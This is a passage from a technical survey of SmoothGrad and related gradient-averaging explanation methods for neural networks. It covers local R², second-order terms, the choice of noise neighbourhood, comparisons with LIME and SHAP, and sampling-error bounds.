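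At the point (1, 1) the averaged gradient is (1, 1), so the linear model predicts 1 + δ₁ + δ₂. With σ = 1, its R² is 0.67. Lowering either input to 0 brings the predicted and actual outputs to 0. When both inputs are 0, the actual output is still 0, but the linear model predicts −1 because it subtracts the same loss twice. Each weight correctly describes the effect of changing one input alone, but adding the effects gives the wrong answer when both inputs change. This matters whenever people use an explanation to reason about several changes at once.

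Slopes can also cancel without an interaction, as they do for x² around zero. R² is 0 there too, so the output can depend on an input whose weight is zero.

### Adding a second-order term

Much of what the linear model misses may be quadratic, and a quadratic term can represent interactions between pairs of inputs. Let H be the Hessian of the smoothed network at x₀. The best quadratic model adds ½ δᵀHδ to the linear model and adjusts the constant to keep the mean correct. The quadratic term explains additional variance equal to ½σ⁴ times the sum of the squared entries of H. For max(0, x) at zero, it raises the share of variance explained from 73% to 97%.

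Torop and colleagues estimate H by applying Stein's lemma to the gradient instead of the output:

H = E[δ ∇f(x₀ + δ)ᵀ] / σ²

The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw noise δ and compute the gradient at x₀ + δ.
2. Multiply every entry of the noise by every entry of the gradient, which gives a square matrix.
3. Average these matrices over many draws and divide by σ².
4. Average the result with its transpose, because a finite sample gives a slightly asymmetric matrix.

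For x₁x₂ at the origin, the gradient at a noisy input is (δ₂, δ₁). Multiplying δ₁ by the slope for x₂ gives δ₁², whose mean is σ². Dividing by σ² gives an off-diagonal entry of 1 in H, which is the interaction that the averaged gradient missed. For max(0, x) at zero, the slope is 0 when the noise is negative and 1 when it is positive. The mean product of noise and slope is 0.4σ, so H is 0.4/σ, the correct curvature of the smoothed function.

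The averaged gradient comes from the same samples and takes almost no extra computation. Storing H is the most demanding part, since H has 614,656 entries for a 28-by-28 image and about 72 billion for a 299-by-299 colour image.

Averaging can hide interactions as well as slopes. Torop and colleagues trained a small network on the function Kx₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, their method gave an interaction of about 2.5 for all but the smallest noise scales. This is the mean of the four values, but it describes no quadrant well. Over a Gaussian neighbourhood, the term 2.5x₁x₂ accounts for only about 11% of the function's variance.

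### Errors measured on image networks

Torop and colleagues also measured how closely these local models match trained networks. They sampled points uniformly from a ball around each test image and computed the mean squared difference between the local model and the network at those points, which they call the perturbation mean squared error. They used 200 images for a fully connected network on MNIST and 100 images for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a 101-layer network. The errors below are for the logit of the predicted class.

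| Network | Radius | Gradient at the image | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad plus second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.0042 | 0.0000045 | 0.00000096 |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.067 | 0.00039 | 0.000067 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.00098 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 1 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 101 layers | 1 | 60 | 0.033 | 0.0069 |

A radius of 0.25 on MNIST changes a typical pixel by about 0.009, or two levels on a 256-level grey scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even at this small radius, SmoothGrad's error was roughly 900 times smaller than the plain gradient's, and adding the second-order term reduced it nearly fivefold again. The second-order model had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius in the main experiment.

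Torop and colleagues also replaced each ReLU with a rounded version, SoftPlus, and took the gradient of the smoothed network. On the 18-layer network at radius 1, this gradient had an error of 0.52, close to the 0.49 of SmoothGrad, which uses Gaussian averaging. The gap was wider with second-order terms, as the error was 0.25 with SoftPlus and 0.12 with Gaussian averaging.

The plain gradient's errors are surprisingly large. They quadruple whenever the radius doubles, as they would if the slope were wrong by the same amount at every radius tested. On MNIST, the error corresponds to a gradient that differs from the best slope by a vector of length 7. But in the same paper, Torop and colleagues tried to change the network's decisions by moving images a distance of 0.5 along each explanation's direction. Accuracy fell to 82.8% with the plain gradient and 81.8% with SmoothGrad, against 99.5%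 for random directions. The two explanations' directions were about equally effective, which is hard to reconcile with a 900-fold difference in error unless the gradients differ mainly in length. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks used gradients of the probability rather than the logit, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about the error figures.

The gain from the second-order term also depends on how the constant is chosen. Torop and colleagues set it to f(x₀) instead of fitting it, to isolate the effect of the slopes and curvature. For max(0, x) at zero with Gaussian noise and σ = 1, this gives an error of 0.25 with the slope alone and 0.05 with the quadratic term added. About 60% of that improvement comes from a more accurate mean output, and the rest comes from following the function's shape. The published errors don't separate these two effects for image networks.

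Torop and colleagues did not divide the errors by the output's variance, so the errors can be used to rank methods on the same network but not to calculate the share of behaviour each method explains. SmoothGrad's error was smaller on the 101-layer network than on the 18-layer one, perhaps because the deeper network is closer to linear or because its logits vary less.

Converting an error into an R² requires the length of the averaged gradient, because the linear part of a network with d inputs has variance ‖ḡ‖²ε²/(d + 2) over a ball of radius ε. On MNIST at radius 0.25, an averaged gradient of length 1 would give an R² of about 0.95, and a longer one would give more. On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 1, a length of 10 would give about 0.06 and a length of 100 about 0.87. The MNIST fit is therefore probably very good, but the CIFAR-10 fit could be good or bad. The error also varied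 widely between images, and for SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 its standard deviation was 0.75, larger than its mean of 0.49.

### Recent measurements on vision models

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures how far a linear prediction remains accurate for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector of features. For each image, it finds the distance, in grey levels, at which the Jacobian's prediction differs from the actual change by more than a set tolerance. According to the paper, the gradient changes little between neighbouring linear regions, so a linear prediction may hold across many of them.

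How far linearity extends also depends on direction. *Neural Expansion* (2026) moved each of 50 MNIST images along different directions until the cosine similarity between the network's output and its linear prediction fell below 0.95. In an untrained network, this happened at distances between 0.2 and 0.4. After training, it happened at about 0.4 along the directions that affect the output most and at about 1.2 along those that affect it least. Part of this difference may come from the measure, because similarity easily stays high when the output hardly changes.

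### Recent measurements on language models

The closest counterpart to local R² in language models is in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026). A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into features, each with its own direction, and only a few of them are active at a time. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues selected the 16 most active features at one layer and randomly kept or removed each one. They fitted an additive model to the effects of 256 combinations and tested it on 128 others. They removed features rather than adding Gaussian noise, but used the same measure, the share of the output's variance that the best first-order fit leaves unexplained.

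The tests covered three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject. At one fixed layer per model, about two thirds or more of the way through the network, the median unexplained share was between 1.5% and 8%. At the earliest layers tested, it was between 11% and 32%. Changes at an early layer pass through more of the network, so they have more chances to interact. Halving the size of each removed contribution lowered the unexplained share in eight of nine settings.

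The result also depended on the choice of features. When Ma and colleagues replaced the features with random rotations that spanned the same space, the unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.2% to 12%. Rotating the inputs does not change R² under Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, but removing whole features tests activations that depend on how one defines the features.

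The effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 directions that other researchers had published for steering Llama-3.1 8B towards correct answers, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. An additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. The worse fit could also be because the directions acted at 16 different layers, or because the outcome was accuracy rather than a logit.

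Sometimes a linear model is inaccurate mainly because its weights are too large. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used gradients to predict how a small transformer's output would respond to changes in its activations. As the changes grew from size 5 to size 8, the gradient's R² on unseen changes fell from 0.943 to 0.818, because the output saturated and moved less than predicted. Multiplying all the weights by a single fitted number raised R² to 0.960, so the relative sizes of the weights were nearly right. On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a rescaled additive model reached an R² of 0.983 on measures of the model's refusals, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it.

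Rescaling can't make up for interactions the linear model leaves out, though. Erramilli also built an artificial system with 64 components and four effects, two of which involved pairs of components. Every first-order method had an R² below 0.5, while a method that included pairs predicted the output almost perfectly.

Evidence from text inputs also favours including interactions. *SPEX* (2025) fits models of interactions by masking parts of the text. On long inputs, it was significantly more faithful on all three datasets than methods that score each part separately. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that the faithfulness of a first-order fit levels off, and that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a group of words interacts, subsets of the group tend to have effects too. A first-order model would therefore still detect many of the important words, but not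 how they combine.

An effect that looks like an interaction between inputs may be linear in terms of variables deeper in the network. Erramilli compiled a program that detects "A followed by B" into a transformer, so the meaning of each internal variable was known. An additive model that used only the current and previous letters explained about half of the detector's variance. The additive fit became exact when the model also included the network's own variable for the completed pattern.

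## Which neighbourhood should the gradients be averaged over?

Whether an input matters depends on how much it might change. For min(x, 5) at x = 8, lowering x by 1 has no effect, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output from 5 to 0. The neighbourhood used for an averaged gradient specifies which changes to consider, so it is part of the question being asked. Agarwal and colleagues define SmoothGrad for any distribution of nearby inputs, though Gaussian noise is the usual choice.

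### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. Let G be the set of simple models allowed as explanations, such as all linear models. Each of them has a largest loss somewhere in the input domain. The smallest of these largest losses is

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of the loss between f and g at x)

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst-case loss of the best single simple model. By the theorem, any explanation of the prediction at x₀, however accurate over its own neighbourhood, has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) over some other neighbourhood of x₀.

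The proof constructs this second neighbourhood by finding the input in the whole domain where the explanation has the largest loss, then sampling uniformly along the straight line from x₀ to that input. The largest loss on the line is therefore the largest loss anywhere in the domain, which is at least d(f, G) for any simple model.

For example, let f(x) = max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and explain it at x₀ = 0.5. The line with slope 1 through the origin is exact from 0 to 1, but at −1 it predicts −1, where the true value is 0. The best single line for the whole range, 0.5x + 0.25, is never off by more than 0.25. The theorem therefore guarantees that the slope-1 line is off by at least 0.25 somewhere, and its actual worst error is 1.

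This result is weaker than its name suggests. The proof makes the explanation fail by extending the second neighbourhood to include the worst input in the domain, which may look nothing like x₀. It does not show that the explanation fails on any neighbourhood a person would care about. The theorem also concerns the largest loss, not the average. If a network is linear except for one narrow spike, d(f, G) is about half the spike's height, even though a line fits almost everywhere. If the network is exactly linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. It does follow, as Han and colleagues conclude, that looking for the best explanation is futile until one has specified a neighbourhood.

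### How far Gaussian noise reaches

The noise scale σ sets the typical change to each input number, but the total distance from the original also depends on the number of inputs, d. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squared numbers, each with mean σ², so its mean is dσ². Its standard deviation is σ²√(2d), which is small compared with the mean when d is large. Almost all noisy copies therefore lie at a distance of about σ√d from the original, and hardly any lie much closer.

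A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input numbers, so noisy copies lie about √3,072 × σ ≈ 55σ from the image, give or take 1%. Torop and colleagues used this relationship to choose σ when they measured how well local models fit. For a ball of radius r, they tried r/√d, where d is the number of inputs, as well as three quarters and half of that value. At their largest radius, 1, r/√d is 0.018, or about five levels on a 256-level grey scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

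People who make saliency maps usually add much more noise. Smilkov and colleagues expressed σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They judged by eye that 10% to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image, and noted that the ideal level depends on the input. The next table converts noise scales into distances, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

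| σ | Distance, CIFAR-10 image | Distance, 299-by-299 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 0.018 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 104 |

For comparison, if a CIFAR-10 image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the image is a distance of about 14 from a uniform grey square. Noise of 20% moves the image nearly as far as replacing it with the grey square would, though in a different direction.

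So typical maps average over regions 5 to 11 times wider than the widest one on which Torop and colleagues measured the fit, if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. If they standardised the pixels, as is common, the mismatch is larger, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 stretches the range to 4, and a noise level of 10% to 20% then corresponds to a distance of 22 to 44. Their small errors are therefore not evidence that a typical SmoothGrad map describes the network well over its own neighbourhood. The fit there could be worse, because more neurons switch, or better, as in the ripple example, where the linear trend dominates at large σ. Computing the local R-squared at the σ that produced the map would show how good the fit is.

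*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) adds even more noise. It trains copies of a network using the network's gradients, and on CIFAR-10 it sets σ to the standard deviation of the whole dataset. The copies performed no worse with SmoothGrad than with plain gradients, so even heavily averaged gradients retain a good deal of information about the network.

The scale of the inputs matters as much as σ itself. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports σ = 0.1, which is 10% of the range for pixels from 0 to 1, but only 2% for photographs standardised to run from −2.12 to 2.64, a common range for ImageNet. Such differences can change the result, since *SAM* (2020), a study of how explanations depend on their settings, found that SmoothGrad's maps are highly sensitive to σ.

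### Too little noise

With very little noise, the average is nearly the same as the plain gradient. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to most noisy copies staying in the linear region they started in, where the gradient is constant. This is probably not literally true of large networks. If the borders between regions get closer as neurons are added, as Hanin and Rolnick found, even noise of 0.0001 per pixel crosses many of them in an image network with a million neurons. More likely, the copies do change region, but too few neurons switch on or off to change the slopes much.

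Goh and colleagues tested noise scales (σ) from 0.0001 to 2 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 patches with the highest importance in each image's map with random values, one after another, and recorded how fast the class score fell. A smaller area under this curve means that the patches marked as important matter more to the classifier. On DenseNet-121, an image classifier, the area was 21.2 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5, and 23.5 for σ = 0.0001 and 2. If their inputs had the standardised range above, the best values of σ were 6% to 11% of that range, fairly close to the rule of thumb.

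However, SmoothTaylor multiplies each slope by the change in its input before averaging, so it does not compute the averaged gradient. With Gaussian noise, Stein's lemma shows that the result is −σ² times the diagonal of the smoothed network's Hessian. For a linear network, this is zero apart from sampling error, whatever the weights are. The test therefore measures curvature more than slopes, and it supports the 10% to 20% rule only indirectly.

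### Smoothness against faithfulness

Goh and colleagues also searched separately for each photograph, once for the σ that made the score fall fastest and once for the σ that made the map smoothest. Lower values are better in both columns of the DenseNet-121 results.

| Choice of σ | Area under the score curve | Roughness of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 21.20 | 1.19 |
| Tuned for a fast fall in score | 19.55 | 1.14 |
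| Tuned for smoothness | 22.14 | 0.99 |

The smoothest maps were worse at finding important patches than maps made with one fixed σ. Some of the gain in the second row comes from using the same score to choose σ and to evaluate the result.

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat this trade-off more formally. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and those of its smoothed substitute, summed over the data. They measure a proxy instead, because many explanation methods never construct the substitute explicitly. The proxy is the change in a gradient map's average spatial frequency when a method smooths the map. This frequency is higher for maps with finer detail. The averages below cover 1,000 images, and the values are multiplied by 10,000.

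| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same design with rounded ReLUs | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by about 27% in the plain ReLU network, 6% in ResNet-50 and less than 1% in the transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that the gap is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same network and data, so these percentages allow only a rough comparison between networks. The gap also depends on σ and vanishes as σ goes to zero.

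The proxy ignores where detail appears, so shifting a map sideways until it highlights the wrong object would leave the gap at zero. The proxy is unnecessary for SmoothGrad, because the averaged gradient is the substitute's gradient and can be subtracted from the plain gradient directly.

A deeper problem with reading the gap as unfaithfulness is that the gap measures agreement with the slope at the input itself, so the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. In the ripple example, the plain and averaged slopes at zero differ greatly, so the gap is large, yet the averaged slope better predicts the effect of a change of size 1. Smoothing makes the gradient less faithful to very small changes and may make it more faithful to larger ones. This is a loss only if the person reading the map cares about changes smaller than the noise.

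### Keeping the noise within range

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that Gaussian noise produces impossible pixel values. With 20% noise, a black pixel has a 50% chance of becoming darker than black, while a mid-grey pixel has only about a 1% chance of leaving the valid range. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 12.6% of noisy pixel values were out of range. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they have the same defect.

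Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise scale:

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearer end of the range) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level. Zhou and colleagues set c to 0.95, which makes the denominator 2.24. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 gets σ = 0.22, one at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise. The stated aim is to keep at least 95% of values in range, but the rule is stricter and keeps at least 97.5%.

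On VGG16, an image classifier, AdaptGrad's maps scored 0.561 on a measure of how concentrated a map is, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. This is evidence that AdaptGrad produces cleaner maps, but not that it gives a better local model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such measures evaluate explanations only indirectly. They also say that c must still be chosen empirically and that using the nearer end of the range may leave more of the original speckle.

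AdaptGrad also averages over a different neighbourhood, so it doesn't just give a cleaner estimate of the old average. Its noise depends on the image, so each image has its own smoothed network, and the maps of two images are no longer gradients of the same function. In a picture with a black background, the background pixels never vary, so the average describes their slopes only where they are exactly black, which may be what someone wants for handwritten digits.

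### Straight paths

Integrated Gradients averages along a line instead of a cloud. It needs a baseline z, such as a black image, and gives input i the score

(xᵢ − zᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from z to x)

By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes along the line from z to x is the sum of each input's slope times (xᵢ − zᵢ). Integrating that rate gives the total change, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(z). For min(x, 5) at x = 8 with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first five eighths of the way and 0 afterwards. The score is 8 × 5/8 = 5, which is how much the output falls when x drops to 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives almost zero at the same point.

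A drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. Goh and colleagues point out that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, and that a black pixel gets a score of zero however much it matters, because xᵢ − zᵢ is zero. On DenseNet-121, replacing the black baseline with random noise reduced the area under their score curve from 23.6 to 21.5, though they note that a noise image is an outlier too.

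### Switching features on and off

LIME and KernelSHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction, remove whole features. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analyse the image version of LIME, which works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels.
2. Make 1,000 copies, and in each one replace every patch with its average colour with probability 1/2.
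3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies with fewer replacements.

The weighting makes LIME less local than its name (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) implies. With 60 patches, nearly every copy has about half of them replaced. At the default setting, such a copy has about half the weight of the original image. The neighbourhood therefore centres on images with about half their patches replaced, far from the original.

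If all copies have equal weight, each patch's coefficient is the mean output with the patch present minus the mean output with it absent. Garreau and Mardaoui work this out for a detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p patches, each gets a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1), because the other p − 1 patches are all present in only that fraction of the copies. With five patches, each coefficient is 1/16, although hiding any one of them in the full image changes the output from 1 to 0.

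KernelSHAP uses the same switches but weights the copies differently, favouring those that keep almost none or almost all of the features. With ten features, the copies that keep one have nearly three times the total weight of the copies that keep five. Occlusion, a simpler method, removes one feature at a time.

The product x₁x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to 0, shows how much the neighbourhood matters. By symmetry, all three inputs get the same weight.

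| Method | Weight of each input |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, any σ | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 |
| KernelSHAP | 1/3 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1/4 |

All of these are correct. Removing one input lowers the output by 1, sharing the output equally gives each input 1/3, and adding an input raises the output by 1/4 on average when each of the other two is present half the time.

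LIME is also related to averaged gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum of each pixel's weight times its difference from the replacement colour. For other models, they substituted the average gradient along the line from the image to its fully replaced version for the weights, which gives Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. They then took the five highest-scoring patches under each method and divided the number of shared patches by the number of distinct ones. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 for a 12-layer one. For three large ImageNet networks it was between 0.35 and 0.43, or about three shared patches out of five, while random choice would give 0.05. The path average can therefore replace LIME on simple networks but only partly on large ones. It fails for random forests,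 whose gradient is zero wherever it exists.

Switches can also miss an effect completely. Han and colleagues give the example of sin(wx) at an input where wx is a multiple of π. The output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so on/off methods give the feature no weight, even though the function rises and falls in between. They recommend additive noise for continuous inputs and switches for binary ones. They found no existing method suitable for inputs with several discrete values.

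### Inputs the network never meets

The main objection to Gaussian neighbourhoods is that they consist of images unlike real photographs. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and random noise points almost entirely in other directions. If realistic changes to a CIFAR-10 image spanned 30 of its 3,072 dimensions, only about 1% of the noise's squared length would lie along them. Training constrains a network much less on images unlike its training data, so the average partly describes behaviour that the network never shows in use.

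Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, found that the recommended 10% to 20% noise is enough to push images across the decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. They hypothesise that SmoothGrad works because this noise lets it pick up slopes from the boundary, where the class probability changes fastest. But the average then includes slopes from noisy copies that the network assigns to another class, which a reader may not want in an explanation of the original decision.

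NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights rather than to the input. It uses enough noise to lower accuracy 5% of the way to chance, so a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would fall to 86%. A similar rule for input noise would at least tie σ, the standard deviation of that noise, to a measurable drop in accuracy. NoiseGrad avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it does so by averaging gradients from altered networks, and people want an explanation of the original network.

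Another response is to train the network on noisy inputs. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training made the maps sharper, and that the clearest maps came from adding noise both during training and when averaging the gradients. But training with noise produces a different network, so this doesn't help explain one already in use.

A third approach samples more realistic neighbours. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which studies attacks that reconstruct a classifier's training images, averages gradients over either Gaussian noise or transformed versions of an image that keep its content recognisable. Both averages are meant to cancel the parts of the gradient that point away from realistic images. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) indirectly supports adapting the neighbourhood to the data. In its experiments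 with image generators, stronger smoothing moved samples away from the training data, but the samples stayed closer to realistic images when the smoothing followed the shape of the data than when it was equal in all directions.

Using realistic neighbours does not fully answer the objection. Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data and the network computes 5x₁ − 4x₂, so that on real data the output equals their common value. The gradient is (5, −4) everywhere, so averaging it over realistic inputs still gives (5, −4). A reader would conclude that raising x₂ lowers the output, but in real data x₁ rises with x₂ and the output rises too. Averaging cancels only the parts of the gradient that vary from one neighbour to the next. To describe realistic changes, the gradient must also be projected onto the directions in which real data varies, which here gives (0.5, 0.5).

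Projection requires knowing those directions, which usually come from a second model trained on the data, and any error in that model becomes an error in the explanation. Projection also discards information that some people need. The weights (5, −4) are useless for predicting the network's output on ordinary data, but they show what will happen if one of the two sensors fails.

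## How is the average estimated, and how stable is it?

No formula gives the averaged gradient of a deep network, so SmoothGrad estimates it from a random sample of noisy inputs. Two runs on the same image therefore give slightly different maps. The maps for two nearly identical images can also differ, even with unlimited samples.

### The sampling algorithm

To explain one logit at an input x₀:

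1. Choose the noise scale σ and the number of samples n. Start a running total with a zero for every input number.
2. Draw an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ for each input number, and add these to x₀.
3. Run the network forward on the noisy input.
4. Run backpropagation from the chosen logit to get the gradient at the noisy input. Keep the same logit throughout, even if the network assigns some noisy copies to another class.
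5. Add this gradient to the running total, signs included.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are n gradients, then divide the total by n.

This takes n forward and n backward passes, while the plain gradient takes one of each. The copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can process many at once. Step 5 often causes confusion. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients, but Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, which, as explained earlier, gives a different quantity.

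Most published work uses between 10 and 100 samples. Smilkov and colleagues used 50 and saw little change in their maps beyond that. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses 20. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how the pixels of a training image influence a prediction, uses about 50.

### How the error shrinks

Write ĝ for the average of n sampled gradients. In their work on the theory of gradient smoothing, Zhou and colleagues prove that such an estimate is unbiased and converges to the true average. Because the samples are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the mean squared error is

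E[‖ĝ − ḡ‖²] = V/n, where V = E[‖∇f(x₀ + δ) − ḡ‖²]

V measures how much the gradients vary across the neighbourhood. With n samples, the typical error is √(V/n), so halving it takes four times as many samples. Going from 50 samples to 200 halves an error that may already be hard to see, which fits what Smilkov and colleagues observed.

Fifty samples may still be too few. In the ripple example x + 0.1 sin(50x) with σ = 0.1, the averaged slope is 1 and V is 12.5. With 50 samples, the typical error is 0.5, half the averaged slope. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,250 samples.

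Sampling error also inflates the local R², because the squared length of ĝ exceeds that of ḡ by V/n on average. For the ripple with 50 samples, the estimated R² would be about 0.83 when the true value is 0.67. One remedy is to split the samples into two halves, average each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. This gives an unbiased estimate of ‖ḡ‖², because the errors in the two halves are independent.

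Agarwal and colleagues give a sample size that guarantees a chosen accuracy. If no gradient is longer than G, the estimate is within a distance ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − p when

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/p)

Here d is the number of inputs and C is an unspecified constant. Because of the logarithm, the requirement grows slowly with d. With p = 0.05, it triples when d goes from 10 to 268,203, the number of inputs in a 299-by-299 colour image.

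Their proof has a gap, because it needs each entry to be accurate to ε/√d, which can take d times as many samples as they allow. But the result is true, and it holds even without d. V is at most G², and replacing one sample moves the average by at most 2G/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent samples, then gives an error of at most

(G/√n) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/p)))

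with probability at least 1 − p. To get within 0.1G with 95% confidence, about 1,200 samples are enough for any number of inputs. This is pessimistic, since G is the length of the longest gradient anywhere. Agarwal and colleagues also found that far fewer samples were enough in practice than their theory required.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality for a single entry of the gradient. The inequality has no unknown constant. If the slope always lies in an interval of width R, the average of n samples is within t of the true average with probability at least 1 − p when n = R² ln(2/p)/(2t²). The ripple's slope has R = 10, so an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 18,400 samples. A calculation from the actual variance gives about 4,800.

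The guaranteed limit on a deep network's slopes is a product of the sizes of its weight matrices, so it can be enormous. Binder and colleagues show that some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards through the network by modified rules, avoid this dependence on the weights. In the simplest form, every score lies between 0 and 1, and 185 samples give an accuracy of 0.1. But an image's scores add up to at most 1, so an error of 0.1 would be much larger than a typical pixel's score.

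### Gradients or outputs

Stein's lemma also allows the average gradient to be estimated from outputs alone, by averaging δ f(x₀ + δ)/σ² over the noise, but this can take many more samples. For a linear function f(x) = w · x, every gradient is exactly w, so one backward pass gives the right answer, while the output-only estimate still needs many samples to average out the noise.

For the output-based estimate, subtract f(x₀) from each output first, so that a large constant doesn't add noise of its own. Each sample then contributes δ(w · δ)/σ². Its mean is w, but its mean squared length is (d + 2)‖w‖², because the noise points mostly in directions that have nothing to do with w. Subtracting ‖w‖² leaves a variance of (d + 1)‖w‖², so after n samples the typical error, relative to the length of w, is

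√((d + 1)/n)

| Number of inputs | Relative error with 50 samples | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.57 | 1,600 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 7.8 | 307,300 |
| 268,203 (299-by-299 colour image) | 73 | 26.8 million |

A least-squares fit, as in C-LIME, makes better use of the same outputs. It recovers a linear function exactly from d + 1 samples but has no unique solution with fewer, because there are d + 1 unknowns and each output supplies only one number. Each gradient supplies d numbers. The sample bounds of Agarwal and colleagues also favour gradients, with a factor of d for C-LIME and only ln d for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments, which had at most 15 input features.

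Estimating the average from outputs can work better than estimating it from gradients when a function has steep thresholds. Suppose a function of one variable rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, centred on the input, and the noise has σ = 1. The averaged slope is 0.4. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that no noisy input lands on the ramp, and the gradient-based estimate is then 0. If one lands there, the estimate jumps to 20. The output-based estimate has a typical error of 0.08.

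### The same input twice, and two similar inputs

The difference between two independent runs has a mean squared length of 2V/n, so reruns agree more closely with more samples. Fixing the random seed makes reruns identical, which hides the error without reducing it. A better check is to record the variance of each pixel's slope across the samples. Dividing this variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of that pixel's average slope. Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad, a method that displays the variance itself to show where slopes are locally unstable.

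For similar inputs, smoothing limits how fast even the exact average can change. Write the average as

ḡ(x) = ∫ ∇f(y) q(y − x) dy

where q is the Gaussian density. Moving x leaves the gradient at every point y as it was and changes only the weight that point gets. If the input moves a distance r, which is small compared with σ, the old and new neighbourhoods overlap almost completely and most weights hardly change. Since no gradient is longer than G, the change in ḡ is at most

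G ∫ |q(y − x) − q(y − x′)| dy = 2G(2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1)

This is 0.08G for a move of 0.1σ, 0.77G for a move of σ, and approaches 2G for large moves. It never exceeds the 0.8Gr/σ given earlier. The robustness theorem of Agarwal and colleagues has 0.5 in place of 0.8 because the proof bounds half of the integral above and then uses that as a bound on the whole integral.

The limit doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs, but changing every value in an image by the same small amount gives a larger r when the image has more values. In a CIFAR-10 image, an invisible change of one level in every value, on a 256-level scale, moves the image by 0.22. With σ = 0.1 that is 2.2σ, and the limit allows the averaged gradient to change by up to 1.46G. The same change moves a 299-by-299 colour image by about 20σ, where the limit is no tighter than the obvious 2G. Typical changes in the averaged gradient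 may be much smaller than this worst case.

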